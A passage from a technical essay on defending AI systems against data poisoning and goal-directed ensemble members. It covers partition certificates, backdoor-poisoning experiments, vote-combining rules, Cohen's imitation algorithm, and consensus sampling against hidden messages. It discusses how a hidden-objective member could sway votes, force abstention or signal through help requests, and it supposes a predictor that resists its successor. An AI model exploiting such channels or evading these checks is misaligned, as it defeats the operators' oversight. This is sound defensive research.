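additions or removals, or one fewer if the margin is even and ties go to the runner-up. This number is the answer's certificate.

Editing a document counts as a removal and an addition, because the edited version may belong in a different part. The 38–13 vote therefore survives 12 additions or removals but only six edits. If the rule used something that editing doesn't change, such as a document's catalogue number, the edited version would stay in the same part and the vote would survive 12 edits.

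The certificate holds whatever the documents contain, even if one document completely controls a network. If the data already contain 12 or fewer planted documents, the ensemble would have given the same answer without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when an input contains a particular trigger, as long as the trigger has no effect without planted training data. The operator doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, because each answer comes with its own certificate. A certificate shows that no small set of documents is responsible for an answer, but not that the answer is right.

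### What the certificates cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that an ensemble labels correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The last column of the table shows how many additions or removals Levine and Feizi's ensembles could withstand at 50% certified accuracy.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
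| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

Splitting the data into more parts allows larger certificates, up to half the number of parts, but leaves each network with less data. Networks trained on about 50 images each labelled 77% of digits correctly but only 23% of photographs. On the harder tasks, adding parts made the certificates smaller because the weaker networks no longer agreed by a wide margin.

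If a network needs n examples to become competent, a dataset of N examples can train only about N/n competent networks, which suggests that no certificate can be much larger than N/(2n). *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the networks learn from as little data as possible, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A developer who wants much larger certificates would then need networks that learn from less data, because a better way of counting votes would not be enough.

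Levine and Feizi also tested a version that protects only against changed labels. All the networks share features learned from the full set of unlabelled photographs, and only the labels are split. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate instead of 44.5%, and it withstood 392 changed labels on half the test photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) states that this version assumes the unlabelled data are trustworthy. A hidden objective that arose while the shared features were being learned could affect every network.

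### Overlapping parts

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, obtained larger certificates by letting the networks' training data overlap. For example, they might split the data into nine parts and train nine networks on three parts each, with each part going to three networks. As in a plain three-way split, each network trains on a third of the data, and a changed document can affect a third of the votes, here three of nine.

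The improvement comes from knowing which networks share each document. If two of a document's three networks vote yes and the third already votes no, changing the document can switch only two votes, so the margin falls by at most four instead of six. In a plain split, the certificate has to cover the case where every changed document reaches a network that votes for the leading answer. Overlap raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on digits, 3.87 on photographs and 4.77 on traffic signs, without reducing ordinary accuracy. In the nine-part example, it would also triple the number of networks to train and run.

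*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second vote between the two leading answers, which improved results by up to 3–4%. Adding this vote to a boosted version of Levine and Feizi's method improved results by about 12–27%.

Overlap could also help an operator trace an odd answer. In a plain three-way split, an odd answer from one network narrows the likely source only to a third of the data. If three of the nine overlapping networks give the same odd answer and share only one ninth of the data, the cause is probably in that ninth. The operator can check by retraining those networks with new seeds. If the odd answer returns, the data are the likely cause; otherwise, it may have been an accident of the earlier training runs.

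### Separate data for privacy

Limiting each record's influence to one vote also protects privacy. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced PATE, which trains "teacher" networks on separate parts of a sensitive dataset. PATE counts the teachers' votes on a question, adds random noise to the counts and releases only the winning answer. Since one person's record can change only one vote, the noise makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether that record was in the data.

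A "student" network then learns from the winning answers to questions drawn from public data. Each answer reveals a little about the private data, so PATE limits the number of questions. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) notes that the privacy loss from each answer is known. The method also works if the data are already separate, as when several hospitals cannot pool their records.

An operator looking for hidden objectives needs to know how many networks dissented and which ones, but PATE conceals this information. The developer could keep the teachers' votes for internal checks and release only the student.

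### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

How well a partition works depends on how many documents it takes to change a network. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 poisoned documents, but not from 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

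Souly and colleagues trained each configuration with three seeds, and 250 poisoned documents reliably implanted the backdoor. If an ensemble's members had differed only in seed, every member would therefore probably have had the backdoor. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples an attack needed.

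If an attack needs a certain number of documents to work, splitting the data should weaken it. A random split into 51 parts would put about five of the 250 documents in each part, far fewer than the 100 that failed. The certificate doesn't guarantee this, because it covers at most 25 changes and the documents would reach nearly every part. An attacker who knew the splitting rule could write documents that fall into chosen parts, but if each network still needed 250 of them, controlling 26 of the 51 networks would take 6,500.

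If the share matters instead, a random split doesn't help, because every part contains about the same share of poisoned text as the whole. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that general damage behaves in this way. They measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training text, ε, increased. The relative rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was approximately

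Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a random split, every network would have about the same ε and would deteriorate along with the others.

A biased preference is closer to a hidden objective than gibberish is. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted online discussions that favoured one of two entities. In a model with 65 million weights, preference for the favoured entity rose by 3.0 percentage points when these discussions made up 0.001% of the training text, and by 18.6 points when they made up 0.1%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions reduced the 18.6-point rise to 7.4 points. In models with 709 million or more weights, less than 15% of the effect remained after fine-tuning. The number and share of planted texts rose together, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

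It is unclear how many documents it would take to implant a complex objective. Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours and didn't check whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Further training on clean data gradually weakened their backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

### Keeping each source together

A random split can spread one source across many networks. On average, 35 documents from a single website would reach about half of 51 networks. If the developer instead assigns whole sources to parts, each source can influence only one network. The 38–13 vote would then withstand any changes to 12 sources. Assigning whole sources requires knowing where the documents originally came from, which is difficult if websites copy one another or one person runs several of them.

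Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested splitting fine-tuning data by source in *Defense via Consensus*. They trained a separate network on each source, used what the networks agreed on to write new training answers, and trained a fresh network on those answers. In one experiment, four networks learned to recognise what a user wanted, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. The fresh network gave bad advice in only 2.5–5.0% of its medical answers, even when three of the four networks had learned to give it. It also correctly recognised what the user wanted in 86.4–87.5% of requests, compared with 65.8% before fine-tuning.

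Here all the networks had to agree before they could change the original model's behaviour, so one sound network could block the bad advice. When agreement among three was enough, the combined networks gave bad advice in 1, 13 and 36 of 80 answers with one, two and three bad sources respectively. The researchers built these sources themselves, and they acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether independently collected datasets would differ enough.

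Like models from different developers, networks trained on separate parts of the data can disagree without any of them being faulty. Suppose the only evidence that a valve sticks in cold weather is in five incident reports. At most five of the 51 networks will learn about it, and the majority will rate the valve as safe. Majority voting limits the influence of a few documents whether they are accurate or poisoned. An operator who investigated the dissenting networks might find the reports, but one who saw only the vote and its certificate would not.

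### Patterns found in every part

Splitting the data can't isolate something that every part contains. If human writing is divided at random into 51 parts, each part will still contain many examples of people who seek power or resist being replaced. If a hidden objective comes from patterns like these, all 51 networks may acquire it. They might then vote 51 to 0 for the same distorted answer, and that answer would receive the largest possible certificate, 25. The certificate would be correct, because no set of 25 documents caused the error.

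A developer could try to separate these patterns by giving one network technical manuals and another fiction. This might help if the pattern were much more common in one kind of writing. But the networks would also learn such different things that it would be hard to find a question all of them could answer well. Splitting the data this way wouldn't help with an objective that came from the loss or the networks' design.

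### Partitioning for language models

Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing software tools into 500 parts of 100. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model with a billion weights on each part, using small adapters. By vote, the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The median certificate was 249 out of a maximum of 250.

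Running the 500 networks one after another on a single chip took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one network. Adapting only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. With enough chips, all the networks could run at once and answer in 0.3 seconds.

Written answers are harder to certify than single choices, because each word depends on the words before it. The networks have to vote on each word before continuing to the next. If they vote on whole sentences instead, slight differences in wording split the vote. A predictor that returns one probability for a stated answer avoids most of this difficulty, since the networks only have to vote on whether the probability is above a threshold.

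Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes it would take to produce a particular harmful answer, which can be more than it takes to change the answer at all. Suppose 30 networks recommend a low chemical dose, 15 a medium dose and six a dangerously high one. Eight changes could make the medium dose win, but the high dose would need 13.

Partitioning can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of a dataset of human preferences and compared single models with ensembles of 20. The success rate of one of the most successful attacks fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against an ensemble.

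These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data, because all the networks start from the same pretrained model and would share any hidden objective it had. Splitting the pretraining data would reduce capability much more than splitting the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), following a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. If a developer split that text into five parts, each would have 52 billion tokens, enough for a network of 2.6 billion weights by the same rule. With 51 parts, each would have 5.1 billion tokens, enough for only 255 million weights.

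Computation is a smaller problem, because training five networks of the original size on a fifth of the text each would take about as much computation as one full run. But each network would have read far too little text for its size under the rule, and even a unanimous vote of five would withstand only two changed documents or sources.

A developer who already uses smaller networks to check a full-size predictor could train each smaller network on a separate part of the data. If a few documents gave the full-size predictor a hidden objective, most of the smaller networks would not have seen those documents and might answer differently, at least on questions within their ability.

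## How should answers be combined when one network may have a goal?

A guardrail has to allow or block an action, even if five predictors give five different estimates of its risk. Deep ensembles usually average their members' probabilities. Averaging works well against ordinary errors, but it gives every member, including a goal-directed one, some influence over every answer. Other rules limit this influence but block more harmless actions or send more questions to a person.

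### The mean, the median and the highest estimate

Suppose four sound predictors at the water plant estimate the risk at 0.29, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, and the fifth is goal-directed and may return any number from 0 to 1. The middle columns of the table show how far the fifth can move the combined estimate. The guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk is above 0.05, and the last two columns show how many of the five predictors would have to return 0 for an action to get past it. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other three.

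| Rule | Lowest result one member can cause | Highest result one member can cause | Members needed if the sound estimate is 0.30 | Members needed if it is 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.24 | 0.44 | 5 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.297 | 0.303 | 4 | 2 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3 | 3 |
| Highest estimate | 0.31 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The mean works well when the sound estimate is far above the threshold. Even if four members return 0, the fifth's estimate of 0.30 keeps the mean at 0.06, which is still above the threshold. But if the sound estimate is 0.06, a single member can lower the mean to 0.048 by returning 0, which is enough to allow the action. A single member can't lower the median this way, but any three members control it completely.

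Using the highest estimate blocks a dangerous action as long as one sound network rates it above the threshold. But any one network can also block a harmless action, by mistake or on purpose. If each of five sound networks wrongly rates 1 in 100 harmless actions above the threshold, and these errors are independent, using the highest estimate blocks 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, of harmless actions.

An operator can also choose a rule between these extremes. If the guardrail blocks an action when at least two of the five estimates exceed 0.05, it takes four goal-directed members to get a dangerous action through and two to block everything. Requiring fewer high estimates to block an action makes it harder for goal-directed members to get a dangerous action through, but easier for them to block a safe one.

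### An algorithm that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply pessimism to choices between several actions. Their program learns to act as a particular person would, and at each step it either acts or asks the person to. It begins with a list of candidate models of the person, each of which gives a probability for every possible action, and a prior weight for each model. It then repeats these steps:

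1. Update the models' weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the person chose.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it.
4. Act with those probabilities, and ask the person with whatever probability is left over.

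Suppose the program keeps three models and there are two possible actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third model | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest probability | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.5, so the program asks for help half the time. If the second model is the true one, the person will choose each action half the time when asked. Action 1 then has an overall probability of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35, and action 2 has an overall probability of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

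The resulting action probabilities differ from the person's own only to a limited extent. As long as the program keeps the true model, it never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the person would. Including the cases where the program asks the person, the total probability of an action is at most twice the person's own. If the person would take a disastrous action with a probability of one in a million, the probability at that step is at most two in a million, even if every other model assigns the action a high probability.

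Small excesses could still build up over many steps, so the program must ask less and less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, w is the prior weight of the true model and there are A possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum covers all future steps, so it can be finite only if the probability of asking tends towards zero. The program keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, events that would be extremely unlikely if the person always acted remain unlikely when the program acts. This last result requires that the world respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the program chose it.

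The paper illustrates the algorithm with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the algorithm asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the algorithm asked for help on roughly 4% of the steps that needed one.

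The theorem allows for far more asking than the simulation showed. With the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, the limit on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The proof shows that asking eventually becomes rare, but it gives no useful estimate of when, because the sum can't exceed the number of steps anyway. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better limit is possible.

The more serious restriction is realizability, the assumption that the true model of the person is on the program's list. The researchers acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. It clearly fails for an ensemble of five neural networks, because none of them matches the posterior exactly. The method of combining answers still works, but the guarantee no longer applies.

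On a yes-or-no question, the leftover probability is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates. For the water plant, it is 0.31 − 0.02 = 0.29. A guardrail shouldn't ask for help only 29% of the time on such a question. The imitation program chooses at random because the person it copies also varies, but an operator can have the guardrail ask every time the gap exceeds some limit.

### How often could the program have to ask?

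Cohen announced the algorithm in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and one commenter described a case where the program would have to make queries very often. Suppose there are N equally plausible models, only one of them right, and N decisions that could each lead to catastrophe. At one decision, all the wrong models give the same catastrophic action and only the right model differs. At each of the others, one wrong model differs and the rest give the correct answer. The program can't tell whether the model that differs is the right one, so it has to make a query at all N decisions. If the right model had a prior weight of one in a trillion, N could be a trillion.

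Cohen agreed that no algorithm could do better in this case but thought the case unrealistic. Most wrong models make mistakes early, and a single observation may eliminate half of them. After that, the number of requests should depend on how much weight goal-directed models have compared with the true one. Another commenter sketched a version of the algorithm for people who always act predictably. If goal-directed models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true model has a weight of at least δ, the number of requests is roughly

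log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this is about 1,000 requests, which might be tolerable. The commenter who raised the problem feared that ε/δ could be much larger, around 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) if describing the true model took 100 more bits than describing a goal-directed one. Cohen's best guess was that the true model would be simpler, since a goal-directed model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. His opponent answered that a short program can generate a long one, so a part of a model isn't always simpler than the whole. Neither could settle the question by argument, and the answer determines whether the algorithm makes few enough requests to be practical.

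### Could the honest model be eliminated by bad luck?

Abram Demski's post *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) began a longer dispute with Cohen. Demski doubted that an honest model would always stay among those the program keeps. He imagined a program learning to imitate Sally, who has strong opinions about flowers, butter and many other small things. No realistic model gets all of them right. Suppose an honest model happens to understand Sally's views on flowers, while a goal-directed model understands her views on butter. If butter becomes a major part of Sally's life, the program will give the honest model less weight and may drop it. The remaining models could then all be goal-directed, and they could stop answering honestly at the same time.

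The program could drop the honest model after only 20 choices. Suppose the two models start with equal weight and Sally makes 20 choices about butter. The goal-directed model gave each choice a probability of 0.9, and the honest model gave each 0.5. The goal-directed model's weight relative to the honest one then grows by a factor of (0.9/0.5)²⁰, or about 127,000. If α is one in 100,000, the program drops the honest model.

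Realizability rules this out with high probability. If the honest model is exactly right and Sally really does make each choice with probability 0.5, the rival's relative weight is multiplied on average by

0.5 × (0.9/0.5) + 0.5 × (0.1/0.5) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1

The rival can have a lucky run, but its relative weight has no tendency to grow. If Sally actually makes each choice with probability 0.9, the average factor is

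0.9 × (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × (0.1/0.5) = 1.64

The honest model will then eventually be eliminated unless it learns about butter. Demski added that when no model is right about everything, the highest-ranked models can keep changing indefinitely, so there may be no number of models that guarantees an honest one is included.

Cohen replied that gaps in knowledge should affect honest and goal-directed models alike. For every goal-directed model that understands butter but not flowers, there should be an honest model with the same knowledge, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of the two kinds. He also expected an intelligent learner to combine what different models know, for example into one that understands both butter and flowers. But he acknowledged that his argument depends on a search through all reasonable models, and that a less exhaustive search might miss the honest counterpart.

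That exception applies to every practical ensemble. Five networks are a tiny sample of the possible ones, and nothing ensures that each goal-directed member has an honest counterpart. Demski thought that a neural version might need a very large number of networks, because at least one must be both honest and as capable as the goal-directed ones, and each added network requires more compute. Cohen considered extracting sufficiently varied models from neural networks an unsolved but clear problem that was worth working on.

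An operator with only a few networks can avoid the Sally problem by never dropping a network just because its predictions are slightly worse. The ensemble will then disagree more often, because its weaker members make more mistakes.

### Calls for help as a channel

Demski's main worry was that a goal-directed model can influence the world by causing a request for help. It can choose when a person is called, though not what that person does. For example, an automated car could hand over control while the driver is in the middle of a drink. Demski assumed that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit this.

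Cohen answered that the channel is very narrow. If a model makes a wrong prediction to trigger a request, the person's answer eliminates it, so it gets only one request. Choosing one moment out of about a million conveys log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits, roughly as much as four random letters. Other models could interfere with the message by causing their own requests, and the designer could add random ones. Cohen doubted that 20 bits could cause a disaster. As for the driver, the program can notice a few steps ahead that it may need help and tell a person in a simulator to start driving, which gives them time to adjust before the program uses their actions.

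Demski wasn't persuaded that this was airtight. Cohen accepted treating every such channel as dangerous when choosing what to research, but not when estimating the likelihood of disaster, because a 20-bit channel and an unlimited one may differ enormously in practice.

Cohen's claim that a model can cause only one request for help is too strong if models give probabilities. Suppose a goal-directed model gives an action a probability of 0.5 where the true model gives 0.6. The program then asks for help 10% of the time, and each answer is only weak evidence against the goal-directed model. Reducing that model's weight relative to the true model by a factor of 100,000 would take about 570 requests on average. The goal-directed model could therefore cause many requests, though it would have little control over when each one occurs.

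In Cohen's imitation algorithm, Bayes' rule reduces the influence of models that predict the person's actions poorly. Trained networks do not change after training, so a member that keeps causing requests for human input stays in the ensemble unless the operator removes it. Recording how often each member causes a request, and how often the person then agrees with that member, would partly make up for the lack of Bayesian updating.

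### Consensus sampling

The same difficulty arises when members produce a whole text, a theory or a piece of code instead of a probability. Some dangerous outputs, such as an ordinary-looking image that contains a secret message, are practically impossible to recognise by inspection. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require recognising them. It relies on the fact that a model that hides a message in an image gives that image a much higher probability than ordinary models do.

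The operator has k models, assumes that at least s of them are safe without knowing which, and sets a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a model at random and have it produce an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.

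If it rejects the outputs of all R rounds, it abstains.

Here is one round with three theory generators and s set to 2. The third generator is goal-directed and tries to introduce a misleading theory, X.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generator | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second generator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Third generator | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
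| Average of all three | 0.367 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| Probability of acceptance | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0 |

The algorithm never returns X. In each round, it returns A with probability 0.25 and B with probability 0.25, so it rejects the output half the time. The probability that it abstains after four rounds is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The guarantee is that, for any set of harmful outputs,

P(harmful output) ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models)

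The probability of drawing a given output in a round is the average of the k models' probabilities, and multiplying it by the acceptance ratio gives the average of the s lowest. The sum of these averages over all harmful outputs can't exceed the average risk of any s models. Repeating the round up to R times multiplies the risk by at most R. If the safe models each produce something harmful one time in a million and R is 4, the algorithm does so at most four times in a million.

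The same argument limits how much information the other models can convey. They can influence an answer only by choosing one of R candidates from the safe models or abstention, which conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 15, this is 4 bits per answer. As with requests for help, the total grows with use, so 1,000 answers could convey up to 4,000 bits.

Consensus sampling guards much better against a generator that adds theories than against one that omits them. Suppose two sound generators each propose a rare but important theory 1% of the time, and a goal-directed one never proposes it. The average of the two lowest probabilities, 0% and 1%, is 0.5%, so the omission roughly halves how often the theory appears. Omission is probably the easiest way for a generator to steer its results, so an operator would still need to compare the generators on a shared list of theories.

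### The need for overlap

The algorithm is useful only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Their overlap is found by taking the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output and adding these up. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same thing. If more than half the models are safe and their overlap is Δ, then

P(abstention) ≤ (1 − Δ/s)ᴿ

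With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ. Keeping it below 1% could take 44 rounds, which would also raise the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can abstain less without a weaker worst-case guarantee.

Small differences between models add up over a long output. In one of the paper's experiments, two safe models produce strings of 64 bits. For each bit, one model chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other chooses 1 with a probability of 0.52. Their overlap is about 87%, but it would fall to about 11% for strings of 6,400 bits and about 0.1% for strings of 25,600 bits. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models had little overlap even when researchers trained them in the same way.

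Short, tightly specified answers are much more promising. The paper also suggests ways to increase overlap in longer ones, such as having several large models give hints to one small, trusted model that writes the answer. Another option is to multiply the acceptance probability by a constant, capping the result at 1. A factor of 8 makes abstention much rarer but also raises the limit on risk eightfold.

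In the other experiment, researchers used the image model Janus-Pro-7B to draw pictures from 30 short descriptions. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Software could recover the number from all 150 pictures they tested. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and it abstained on 37% of descriptions with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

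This test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect, and the third gave a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to all others. With only 30 descriptions, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%. The test does show how much one uncooperative source increases abstention. By giving no probability to the ordinary pictures, that source halves the chance of acceptance in each round, so the expected abstention rates after one, two, three and four rounds are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, close to the observed rates.

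### An amendment that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often, especially if unsafe models cooperate. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, works the same way for R rounds but records the rejected outputs. If it rejects every output, it takes up to s outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the output with the highest total.

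The researchers simulated groups of safe and hostile models and recorded which kind produced the final response. They counted an abstention as a failure to give a safe response, which makes consensus sampling look worse than it is. Separating abstentions from responses by hostile models gives a different picture:

| Hostile models | Method | From a safe model | From a hostile model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
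| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Amended | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half | Amended | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Cooperating | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Cooperating | Amended | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The amended method returned many more responses from safe models, and a larger share of its responses came from them. But in two of the three settings, it also returned about twice as many responses from hostile models. Whether the amended method is an improvement depends on how harmful a bad answer is compared with no answer. These figures don't measure actual harm, because a response from a hostile model isn't necessarily harmful.

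The amended method's final step can return a misleading theory that the method had already rejected. In the example with three theory generators and R = 2, the method reaches this step 25% of the time, and X is among the rejected theories in 84% of those cases. The method then returns X, because the third generator gives X a probability of 0.9, higher than any generator gives A or B. The amended method therefore returns the misleading theory 21% of the time, while the original method never does.

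The paper's proof adds a term for this risk, (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ, where Z is the probability of accepting an output in one round, R is the number of rounds, and ρ is the probability that the final step returns something harmful. The paper treats the term as negligible for large R. But the amendment was meant to handle cases where the safe models hardly overlap, and the guarantee is weakest in those cases because Z can be very small. If Z is one in a million, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still 99.99% after 100 rounds.

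The paper also proposes learning from mistakes. When someone later judges an output unsafe, the method stops using, for similar tasks, the model that gave that output the highest probability. In simulations, this identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. The method can't help with hidden messages or other harms that nobody recognises.

### Forcing constant abstention

With s = 1, consensus sampling accepts an output in proportion to the lowest probability that any model gives it. One goal-directed member can then force abstention on every question by giving zero probability to everything the others might produce. For larger s, it takes s such members, each producing outputs that no other member would. This is how the choice of s affects an ensemble of five whose sound members overlap:

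| Members assumed safe (s) | Goal-directed members the risk guarantee allows | Goal-directed members needed to force constant abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

The two numbers always add up to five. Setting s to 3 is a reasonable compromise, although fewer than three goal-directed members can still cause frequent abstention. If the sound members are identical and R is 4, one goal-directed member raises the abstention rate from zero to 1.2%, and two raise it to 20%.

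Using the highest risk estimate has the same weakness as s = 1, since a single predictor that always returns 1 would block every action. An operator would soon notice that and replace the predictor. A predictor that returned high estimates only for certain actions, such as installing its successor, would be much harder to distinguish from a cautious one.

Removing a member because it alone objects is dangerous, since it may be the only sound one. If four goal-directed predictors estimate a risk of 0.02 and one sound predictor estimates 0.30, removing the outlier leaves only the goal-directed ones. The operator can test the dissenter on similar questions with known answers. If it also assigns high risks to changes that the plant has already made safely many times, that is evidence of a fault. If it answers accurately, the operator should take its objection seriously, though a member with a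 hidden goal might also answer accurately wherever it can be checked.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. If the water contains bacteria, refusing to add more disinfectant could make people ill. The operator can therefore have every predictor estimate the risk of leaving the dosing alone as well as the risk of changing it, and use the highest estimate for each. If a goal-directed member returned 1 for the change and 0 for leaving the dosing alone, the highest estimate for leaving it alone would still be the sound members' 0.40. Both options would then exceed the threshold, and a person would have to choose.

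## How can one find the inputs on which networks disagree most?

Comparing networks can expose a hidden objective only if someone asks a question on which it changes an answer. Suppose one of five predictors has a hidden objective that affects one question in a million. A test of N random questions includes at least one of these with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

If a case comes up once in a million questions, a thousand random questions have a 0.1% chance of including it, and a million have a 63% chance. For a 95% chance, the operator needs about three million questions, or 15 million answers from the five predictors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually test language models on hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. At a billion questions a day, the one-in-a-million case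 comes up about a thousand times daily.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from small tests. For each question, they measure the probability p that an answer shows a particular bad behaviour, even if most answers are harmless. The highest p rises with the number of questions n, and for that p, −ln(−ln p) increases roughly linearly with ln n. If the worst question in 100 has a p of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.01, extending the line gives a p of about 0.13 for the worst in 100,000. When they used 900 questions to forecast the results of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

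An operator could try to forecast the largest disagreements in the same way. But the method extrapolates from milder disagreements, and a network that responds only to one specific cue might not produce any.

### From sampling to searching

Instead of waiting for a revealing question, the operator can search for one. The problem is to find the input x that maximises

D(f₁(x), …, f₅(x)), subject to R(x) ≥ τ

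Here fᵢ(x) is the answer of predictor i, D measures disagreement (such as the log-odds gap), R scores how realistic the input is, and τ is the lowest acceptable score. For written questions, R could be the average log-probability per word under an ordinary language model.

A search can either screen a large pool of existing inputs or construct new ones. Screening keeps the inputs realistic but misses anything outside the pool. Construction can find inputs outside the pool, but these may be unrealistic, so it depends much more on the realism constraint.

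### Committees, road scenes and photographs

Screening inputs for disagreement began as a way to reduce the number of labels needed for training. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train a committee of an even number of simple learners on the same examples, then screen random inputs until one splits the committee in half. They ask a "teacher" for the correct answer to that input, add the input and its answer to the training data, and train the committee again.

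In their simplest example, the teacher has a secret number between 0 and 1 and reveals whether each query is higher or lower than that number. A query that halves the remaining interval yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give, and queries chosen by large committees yield nearly that much. Twenty halvings shrink the interval to about a millionth of its original length, which would take about two million random queries on average.

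Query by committee reduces the number of questions put to the teacher, but finding those questions can still take a long search. Seung and colleagues note that the time needed to find a query grows as the inverse of the error rate, so if the learners disagree on one input in a million, finding such an input takes screening about a million. If one of five networks has a hidden objective, the inputs that reveal it would split the committee four to one, so an even split is the wrong target.

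Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, construct inputs instead. Their program starts with an input to which several networks give the same label, c. It picks one network, j, and changes the input in small steps to increase

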